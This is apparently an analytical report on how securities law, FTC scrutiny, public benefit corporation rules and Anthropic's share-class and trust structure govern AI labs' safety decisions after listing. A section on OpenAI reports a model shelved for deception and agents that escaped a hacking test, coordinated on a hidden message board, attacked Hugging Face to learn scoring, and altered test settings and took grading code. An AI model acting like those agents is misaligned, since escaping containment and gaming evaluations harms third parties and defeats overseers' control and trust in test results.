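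The other dispute is with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October, the day the S-1 became public, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be expensive and change how it designs its models. The FTC can sue over deceptive claims to customers and the SEC over deceptive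 claims to investors, so both could sue a listed lab that exaggerates its safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, read the October version of Anthropic's S-1 closely and thought the company had played down the danger. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much it is willing to give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also pointed out that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

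Most reporters, by contrast, found the warnings extraordinary. They were comparing the S-1 with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz has the better argument on this point, because the S-1 warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and "could" applies to a one-in-a-million chance as well as a 25% one.

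The legal form explains some of the restraint. Risk factors describe threats to an investment, so even the passage about AI developing faster than Anthropic can evaluate it ends with possible harm to Anthropic's business. The length of the section is also weak evidence of candour, because a company rarely loses a lawsuit for warning investors too much, and each warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told about a risk.

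The understatement that Mowshowitz describes could matter later, because a vague statement gives a lab's directors less protection when they delay a model. If the lab tells share buyers plainly that it will give up revenue for safety, they can hardly claim deception when it does. Anthropic's warning that pauses could reduce revenue provides only part of that protection.

### If OpenAI had been listed in 2026

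Two safety failures at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the rules leave to a company's judgement. Suppose OpenAI had been trading on Nasdaq for a couple of years by then, with a financial year ending in December.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

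No item on Form 8-K covers a decision to hold back an unreleased product. Nasdaq's Rule 5250 requires companies to publish material information promptly, though a company can sometimes delay if it keeps the matter secret. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have lost that option when the Journal's report came out, and Nasdaq could have halted trading and pressed it for a statement. Shareholders generally can't sue over a breach of this rule.

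The outcome then depends on whether the shelving was material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Suppose a lab expects $10 billion of revenue in a quarter and a short delay will cost it $200 million. Few investors would care about losing 2% of that revenue. But if the failed tests meant there was a one-in-four chance that the next models would fail too, at a cost of $8 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion, ten times as large. The lab's own researchers are best placed to estimate that chance, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong.

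The third quarter ended two days after the Reuters report, and OpenAI's Form 10-Q would have been due on 9 November. In that form, management must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue. Because a replacement was due the same month, OpenAI could plausibly have decided that the delay was too short to mention. If the SEC had already adopted half-yearly reports and OpenAI had chosen them, its next regular report would have been the annual one, due on 1 March 2027.

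If OpenAI had been listed, any public statement it made would have had to avoid half-truths. "We delayed the model to improve its quality" could have misled investors if the real reason was that the model deceived people. But the company would not have had to publish the test results. Employees who knew the results could not have traded the shares until the results were public, and nobody could have tipped off a favoured fund.

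The break-in at Hugging Face would have been harder to leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluator METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI has said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the test's settings and took private grading code. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents have escaped their tests several times in recent months and have also hacked government websites.

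A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that puts the company's own systems or data at risk, so the attack on Hugging Face alone would probably not count for OpenAI. It might have counted for Hugging Face if that company were listed. The events on OpenAI's own computers fit the definition much better, because the rule does not require an outside attacker and the SEC has said that even an accident can qualify.

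OpenAI would then have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material. If it had decided on Monday 20 July that the incident was material, the Form 8-K would have been due that Friday. If it had concluded that stolen grading code would not affect its business, it could have filed nothing. That conclusion would have been hard to defend, because an AI company whose agents attack other companies may lose customers and face lawsuits even if it loses little data.

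OpenAI's second-quarter report would have been due on 10 August. Although the quarter ended before the break-in, OpenAI would have had to update its risk factors for any material change since its last annual report. After the Alphabet case, describing escaping agents as only a future possibility would have been reckless. In practice, then, OpenAI would have had to tell investors something about the incident by 10 August.

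Investors would have learned of the legal consequences more slowly. The FTC's subpoena arrived before the third-quarter report was due, but a company doesn't always have to disclose an investigation. In 2012 a federal court in New York held that Goldman Sachs had no duty to reveal that SEC staff planned to recommend charges against it. OpenAI might have disclosed the subpoena voluntarily, especially since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their cybersecurity tests.

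California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A listed company must describe material lawsuits in its regular reports, including any it knows a government is planning. If OpenAI had known of California's plans by 9 November, it should have considered mentioning them that day. Otherwise the suit would have gone into the annual report. Accounting rules would also have required OpenAI to disclose a material loss that was reasonably possible, and to charge it against profit once it was probable and could be estimated.

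Shareholders could have sued the directors under Marchand too. The shareholders would have struggled to show that OpenAI had no system for monitoring safety, since its board has a Safety and Security Committee. They would have had a better chance if agents had escaped again and board minutes showed that directors had known about the earlier cases and done nothing. METR's finding that the agents had organised themselves on a hidden message board would have been valuable evidence, but no rule would clearly have required OpenAI to disclose it in a filing.

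## Can a listed public benefit corporation put safety ahead of profit?

Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) give up profit for safety but doesn't require them to. It protects them well if shareholders sue, but does little to stop shareholders from voting them out. Whether a listed lab puts safety first therefore depends more on its charter and who holds its votes than on its legal form.

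### What the law asks of directors

A company becomes a PBC by saying so in its charter and naming at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer published by CNA. OpenAI's for-profit company promises to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

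The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated public benefit, but it does not rank or weight them. Directors deciding whether to release a model must therefore judge for themselves how much profit a given reduction in risk is worth.

It is hard to hold a director liable for striking the wrong balance. A decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself make a director's decision self-interested.

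Suppose a model fails a test for deception, and fixing it would take three months and cost $5 billion in revenue. The law protects the directors if they read the results, question the safety team and vote to delay. It very probably also protects them if they read the same results and vote to release the model, reasoning that the revenue will pay for better safety research.

OpenAI's charter is stricter than the statute. CNA reports that it requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI's board would therefore find it harder to defend releasing the model, though it could still argue that the release served humanity.

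### How an ordinary company differs

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have a narrower duty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder of Meta argued that its directors should consider the economy as a whole, because most investors own shares in many companies and lose money when one of them harms the others. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. According to *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board, directors must maximise the long-term value of the company they serve. The judge noted that companies can write different duties into their charters.

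The difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation is smaller in practice than it sounds. An ordinary board can also delay a dangerous model if it believes an accident would cost the company more in the end, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that some scholars therefore consider the PBC form nearly redundant. The form matters most when directors can't plausibly claim that a delay will benefit shareholders in the long run, for example because most of the harm from a model would fall on third parties.

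Public benefit corporation (PBC) status also matters when somebody offers to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price they can reasonably get. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors could not have refused just because they did not trust him to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have taken that concern into account.

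A Delaware court confirmed this on 29 July 2026, in its first ruling on the duties of PBC directors. MPower Financing, a private student lender, needed money, and a committee of independent directors negotiated a deal with two existing investors that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued because they thought the committee hadn't looked hard enough for a better offer. The court held that PBC directors don't have to get the highest price, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). It dismissed the case because the shareholders complained only about money, not about how the committee balanced the other interests, and accepted that the committee was independent.

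The ruling is good news for a board that wants to put safety first, but the case didn't test that situation. The PBC law protected MPower's directors even though they had made a financing deal that would hand control to investors, rather than sacrificing profit for a mission. The court also left open whether judges should examine the sale of a PBC more closely in future. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect boards to have "significant protection and flexibility". All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advises PBCs, including Anthropic.

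### Who checks that the company keeps its promise

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on its mission. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the statement sets these out along with facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company has done. The Delaware Code doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although a charter can require both. A lab's board could choose the number of published safety papers as its standard, report truthfully that the number had doubled, and leave out that the lab had halved the time it spends testing each model.

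Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is lower for any company worth more than $100 million. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion.

Listing therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors over the mission. In May 2026, when the company was private and investors valued it at $965 billion, plaintiffs would have needed shares worth about $19 billion to sue. At the IPO price, they need about 24,100 shares. A charity worried about AI safety could buy that many with one rich donor's money and then sue.

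The people a public benefit is meant to help can't sue to enforce it, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a PBC that promises to support a particular city's economy. If the company breaks its promise, the city can't sue. Anthropic and OpenAI name humanity as the beneficiary, so almost everyone who could suffer from an unsafe model is in the same position.

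Even a shareholder with $2 million of stock has a weak case. The shareholder may have lost no money when the company neglected its mission, and so have no damages to claim. Charters also commonly excuse directors from paying damages, and under PBC law a disinterested director normally keeps that protection even after failing to balance the interests. The shareholder could ask a judge to block a model's release, but the model might be out before the hearing. The same rule also lets shareholders sue if they think the board is giving up too much profit.

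A PBC can also stop being one if its board proposes a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Converting an ordinary company into a PBC was once much harder. Delaware required approval from 90% of shares when it created PBCs in 2013, then lowered this to two thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020. A company can make leaving harder by writing a higher threshold into its charter.

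### How listed PBCs have fared

Dammann found only 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, not counting shell companies that had yet to buy a business. Seventeen were still registered. The first, Laureate Education, listed in 2017, and ten joined in 2021, during a boom in new listings. Their average market value was about $4.3 billion in their first year as listed PBCs, and Anthropic was worth about 350 times as much at its IPO price.

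Their missions also conflict less with selling their products. The insurer Lemonade builds charitable giving into its policies. Warby Parker sells glasses and promotes access to eye care, and Coursera sells online courses and promotes access to education. None of these missions is likely to require the company to withhold its best product for months. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a PBC comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and few of these companies seem to have faced that test.

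Dammann compared 17 of the companies with 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long. The PBCs paid lower dividends and had about half as much debt relative to their assets (12%, against 24%). Companies that spend some of their money on a mission would be expected to borrow less, since debt forces managers to put lenders first. Both groups lost money on average, with a return on assets of -17% for the PBCs and -12% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The figures cover only the first year, so they can't show whether a mission fades later.

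Most of the companies had done little to lock in their PBC status. Only four of the 19 charters required more than a simple majority to give it up. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change some other part of the charter, so those companies knew about such rules. Nine companies had share classes with unequal votes, which can protect a mission for as long as the founders believe in it. None made it easier for shareholders to sue. Companies whose law firms had more experience listing PBCs tended to have stronger protections, and Dammann suspects inexperience explains some of the weak charters.

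The shoe company Allbirds gave up its public benefit corporation (PBC) status in 2026 with almost no opposition. It had agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of its peak market value in 2021, and announced in April that it would rent out AI computing power instead, according to Fortune (2026). It also asked shareholders to remove environmental conservation from its charter. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* reports that the stock rose 641%. Investors were presumably excited about AI rather than about the charter. On 3 June shareholders approved the charter change by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The shoe business had already failed, so investors did not force a healthy company to drop its mission. But PBC status did not stop Allbirds from changing course once it found a more profitable business.

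Public shareholders have also voted in the opposite direction, and will apparently accept a mission they expect to cost them little. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted to a PBC in 2021. Wilson Sonsini, which advised on the conversion, counts Veeva and the biotech company United Therapeutics as the first two major listed companies to decide to convert.

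### Does the stock market wear down a mission?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School applied the idea to OpenAI after its board crisis in 2023. According to Board Agenda (2023), he argued that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that even creative governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. A listing could add to the pressure to put profit first through pay, quarterly results, takeovers and the election of directors.

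Employees of a listed lab can see every day what their shares are worth. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* That averages about $44 million each. If the company delayed a model and the stock fell 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, but they still have an incentive to keep the share price up, because a higher price also means more money for their charities.

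This pressure existed before either lab listed. When OpenAI's employees revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal, they were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and the buyers had begun to pull out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees "superstakeholders" because they own shares and the company can't function without them. Microsoft was another, since it had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. The chapter argues that the labs had guarded against ordinary shareholders while giving the same profit motive to those with far more leverage.

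Going public may even make a revolt like that one less likely. Staff who can sell on an exchange don't depend on the next private sale, and those who have already sold some shares have less to lose if the price falls. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. A lab could also pay people partly in shares they receive only if it meets safety targets. But somebody has to measure safety fairly, and these awards usually run for about three years, while the worst effects of a decision might take longer to appear.

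Quarterly results are a problem for safety because delaying a model reduces revenue at once, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Investors can also compare the lab with a rival that released its model on time. Bernstein's study of IPOs offers some of the best evidence that listing changes what a company's researchers do. It compared companies that went public with similar ones that withdrew their IPOs after a fall in the Nasdaq, which has little to do with the quality of any one company. After an IPO, the quality of companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, dropped by about 40%, and many skilled inventors left. The companies bought more inventions from outside instead.

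Most of those companies were far smaller than today's labs, and patenting is different from safety testing. But safety research also takes years to produce results and depends on a few people who could easily work elsewhere, so it could suffer similarly.

Listing does bring some outside scrutiny, as its supporters argue. Anthropic, for example, first disclosed several safety incidents in its S-1. But an auditor has to check a lab's revenue every year, while nobody has to check its mission report, so the scrutiny is strongest on financial results, which the company already has the most reason to improve.

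They also point out that money raised by selling shares is permanent. A shareholder who dislikes a safety delay can sell to somebody else, and the lab keeps the cash. A private lab has to win over investors at every funding round, and they can set conditions. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it gave investors the right to ask for their money back if it didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI will need to prove it's in the public's best interest*. Few shareholders in a listed company could demand that. The advantage is smaller for a lab that expects to sell more shares soon, as Anthropic probably does, because a low share price would mean raising less money from each share it sells.

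Hart and Zingales's own argument is mainly about takeovers. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100 each, and would be worth $130 if it stopped being careful. A bidder who plans to end the careful policy offers $115. Every shareholder would give up the extra $15 a share if refusing to sell would prevent the harm. But with a million small shareholders, no single one can change the outcome, so each sells and the bidder gets the company. Directors who expect this may drop the careful policy themselves to keep the share price up and their jobs safe.

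Hart and Zingales add that many boards wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. PBC status fixes this, and the MPower ruling should help reassure nervous directors. But PBC status doesn't stop shareholders from selling directly to a bidder. As Dammann explains, the bidder could then use its votes to turn the PBC back into an ordinary company, stop spending money on the mission, and resell its shares at a profit.

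The risk of a hostile takeover is the least convincing part of the case against listing the two big labs. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $750 billion at the IPO price, before any premium. Even a bidder with that much money could not win control of either lab, because Anthropic is protected by its founders' votes and its trust, and OpenAI by its nonprofit. A smaller lab with ordinary shares would not have these defences.

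Investors can press for a change of policy without buying the whole company. In June 2020 shareholders in the French food group Danone voted by more than 99% to make it a "mission company", a legal form similar to a PBC. Nine months later, after two investment funds had complained about Danone's poor returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone remained a mission company, but this legal form hadn't protected Faber's position.

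Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a similar experience, although it was not a PBC. It listed in 2015 with a certificate of good social practice from the nonprofit B Lab. In 2017, under pressure from activist investors, it replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its staff. B Lab required Etsy to become a PBC to keep its certificate, and Etsy then gave the certificate up instead. According to CNA, one of its reasons was uncertainty about the law.

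Travis Borden, who advises mission-driven companies, told Business Insider that PBC status gives a board "some kind of cover" against activist investors who threaten to sue it for not maximising profit. PBC status does protect directors in court, but the investors at Danone didn't need to sue. A lab that also wants to protect its directors from shareholders has to change who elects the board.

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors who don't answer to investors may do too much for a mission as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let an independent board, which chose its own members, protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's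 licence, because it considered sales in the occupied territories inconsistent with its values. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and enabled the Israeli partner to sell the ice cream there permanently.

Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions in market value. The ice cream dispute was not the only reason, since investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed bid for a consumer health business in early 2022. But the directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Although they had the right to object, Unilever was able to bypass them, much as OpenAI's staff and investors did when its board dismissed Altman. A lab's directors could face the same problem if they blocked a model that its employees, customers and computing suppliers all wanted.

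## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares trade?

Anthropic's co-founders can win almost any shareholder vote on their own, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors, so public shareholders control neither. If the founders and the trust disagreed about who should be chief executive, the company's rules would favor the trust, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic said in its prospectus that this structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

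### Five classes of shares

An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Some of Anthropic's shares carry only the claim on profits, and others carry only the vote. The table draws on Financial Express, which described the classes in the November prospectus, and on Mowshowitz, who read the October version.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | When it ends |
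|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes | No end date |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders control | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None | Starts to wind down when two or fewer founders or successors remain |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None | No set date |
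| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None | Ends with Class F |

General matters are the things shareholders normally vote on, such as proposals at the annual meeting. At Anthropic, they also include electing three of the seven directors.

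Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's biggest backers, hold Class N shares, so they can't vote against a safety delay. They have other leverage, since Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's, and would struggle to run its models if either cut it off. But Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the services, so both suppliers would also have a lot to lose from a quarrel. If Google or Amazon sold its stake, the buyer would get votes, but other Class A holders would have a smaller share of the votes as a result, because the class as a whole never has more than 49.9% of the vote.

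Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 10,000 shares gets about ten times as many votes as one who has pledged 1,000, regardless of how many shares each keeps.

### How the founders outvote everyone else

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share and the majority decides, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member.

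Suppose the other shares have 1,000 votes in total on a general matter, and all of them go against the founders. The Class F share then counts as about 1,004 votes, which is 50.1% of the 2,004 cast, so the founders win. If Anthropic later issues enough stock to double the other votes to 2,000, the Class F share counts as about 2,008. Anthropic's founders therefore can't lose their majority because the company issues more stock, as founders of other companies can when they rely on shares with, say, ten votes each, a common arrangement.

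After the IPO, each founder also has about 3.2% of the ordinary (Class A) stock, which carries another 1.6% of the total votes, according to Financial Express. When all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes. If they split four to three, the four would outvote the other three and all the public shareholders combined, while owning only about 13% of the Class A stock.

The Straits Times reports that founders lose their vote in Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares, or the company removes them for "cause". Each time a member leaves without a successor, the remaining members need fewer votes for a majority. With three members left, the Class F share would not yet have started to wind down, and two people could direct more than half of the company's votes.

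### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic explained that this status doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. The company wanted directors with a reason to take the public's side in decisions that would affect people far beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called the trust Anthropic's main innovation, built on a special class of shares.

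The trustees' power comes from electing and removing directors, and they don't manage the company themselves. They can also advise its leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

That power grew in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier charter under which the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A commenter thought the company had already raised that much and that the trust could therefore probably elect three of the five directors. If so, the trust was slow to use its power. It had chosen only two directors by mid-2025, and Anthropic did not say that the trust's appointees were a majority until April 2026.

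Outsiders couldn't easily tell which directors Anthropic counted as trust appointees. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, first took the April announcement to mean that the trust had chosen Chris Liddell. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, as a trust appointee. The IPO removed this ambiguity by making her one of the directors whom shareholders elect.

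Some decisions now need support from both the founders and the trust's directors. Under Delaware law, for example, a company generally can't merge unless its board and the holders of a majority of the votes agree, so either the trust's four directors or the founders could block a sale of Anthropic.

### Who would win a dispute over the chief executive?

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit explains, but the board can. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares, in practice the founders, elect the other three.

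Suppose the trustees believe that Amodei has released a dangerous model, and the other founders support him. With every seat filled, the trust's four directors can dismiss him by four votes to three. If one of the four sides with Amodei, he keeps his job by the same margin. The trustees can then remove that director, elect somebody else and have the board vote again. The founders can't prevent this in an ordinary shareholder vote, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's directors. If instead the founders wanted a new chief executive and the trust's directors did not, the founders would lose by four votes to three.

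The board seems to have had an empty seat when Anthropic listed. Jay Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, according to Kingston, which explains why the November list of directors had only six names. The effect on a vote depends on which seat was empty. The Straits Times reported in September that shareholders would elect both Amodeis and one director yet to be named. If nobody had filled that seat, the trust's side would have four votes against two, but one of its four would have to be Yasmin Razavi, whose firm invested in Anthropic. If Razavi held the third shareholder seat, the trust would have only three directors. A three-three tie would then leave Dario Amodei in his job until the trustees filled their fourth seat, unless he stayed out of the meeting.

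Mowshowitz also writes that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. That could matter a great deal, because if the trustees don't fully control that seat, they can count on only three of seven votes, which isn't enough to dismiss anybody.

If the board dismissed Amodei, he would still have his board seat, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC, unless the dismissal was for cause.

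Winning the board vote may not be enough. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days because investors and employees supported him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's structure limits what investors can do with their votes, but it can't stop employees from threatening to leave, and it even gives them a formal way to take the founders' side.

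### Who can overrule the trust?

People who follow AI safety were arguing about the trust's power long before the IPO. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that, by the company's own account, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic had not said how large. If Amazon and Google held many of the votes, investors who cared mainly about profit might easily reach the threshold. Even if shareholders never used this power, trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything shareholders disliked.

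Stein-Perlman thought the trust's power should have limits, since somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or did something illegitimate. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy, because publishing a percentage would have done Anthropic little harm unless the percentage was embarrassing. One person replied that few boards work well and that outsiders should assume this one is no better until they see good evidence otherwise. Another distinguished between structures whose design guarantees failure and those that look sound but fail in practice.

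Under the charter of March 2025, stockholders could overrule the trust in two ways. One required the agreement of holders of 85% of the voting stock. The other required the agreement of holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the stock from the first big funding round, and 75% of the other investors' voting stock. Google and Amazon had no votes, so they could not overrule the trust themselves. Other investors would have needed the founders' agreement, unless they held 85% of the voting stock without the founders.

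On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares, which exist only for special matters of this kind.

Whether this makes the trust stronger depends on whom it is supposed to guard against. Stein-Perlman worried that investors would protect their profits by stripping the trust of its powers, which now looks much harder. But the trust is also the main check on the founders, who seem to need the support of their employees, and no longer that of outside investors, to overrule it.

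Anthropic's employees might be good judges of such a dispute. They know more than outside investors about whether a model is dangerous, and those with the most Class E votes have pledged the most stock to charity. But many of them presumably joined because they trusted the founders, and their remaining shares could fall in value if the company lost its chief executive. OpenAI's employees had similar reasons to back Altman in 2023.

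### What happens when the founders leave

Class E ends when Class F does, so the founders and employees would lose the votes they now have for overruling the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He expects this to happen well after the time when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If both he and the company are right, the trust will be most powerful after the decisions it was created for have been made.

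Once the Class F share is gone, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms, according to KSL. Only one group will face election each year. Most large US companies have abandoned this arrangement this century because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic, which has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, is adopting it partly as a defence against hostile takeovers.

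Suppose the seven directors are split into groups of two, two and three, with one group up for election each year, and a bidder buys enough shares to win every election. The bidder would win two or three seats at the first meeting and would have to wait a year for a majority. If all seven directors faced election each year, it could replace the whole board at one meeting. The delay matters little while the trust elects four directors, because shareholders can elect only the other three. It would matter much more if the trust lost its Class T share.

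Anthropic has planned for the possibility that somebody who doesn't share its mission gets hold of the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but as with any public benefit corporation, they would have a lot of freedom to decide what those provisions required.

### A safety body or a general one?

The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the 2023 design, they serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. As of early December 2026, there appear to be four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist,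 joined in October.

None of them is a specialist in AI alignment. Two of the first five trustees knew the field well: Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND. Both had left by the end of April 2024. Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees Anthropic's main competitor.

Mowshowitz therefore thinks that the trust looks like a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". Before Stubbs joined, Kingston similarly argued that the trustees seemed well suited to questions of foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so to the danger that people lose control of AI. As a sign that the trustees have this danger in mind, Kingston noted that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that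 advises the US government on defence, has written about AI models giving different answers to the same question, according to UA.News. This knowledge is useful for judging test results, but the work isn't alignment research.

The trustees may not need to know a lot about AI safety themselves, because their main job is to choose directors, and they could choose some who do. So far they have mostly picked people who have run large companies. That makes the criticism more serious, because the board may have no independent way to judge whether the company's safety researchers are right.

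The safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Liddell, has the same weakness. Nasdaq doesn't require such a committee or specify its duties, so the board decides them. If the committee meets regularly and gets honest reports from staff, it can give the board the monitoring that was missing at Blue Bell. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since drug companies have to decide whether a profitable product is safe enough to sell. But neither he nor Liddell comes from AI research, and there is no third member to decide if they disagree.

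Both men also have money at stake. Narasimhan's family firm already owned shares, and Financial Express reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth in the IPO. The directors the trust chooses therefore have a reason to care about the share price, although the trustees don't.

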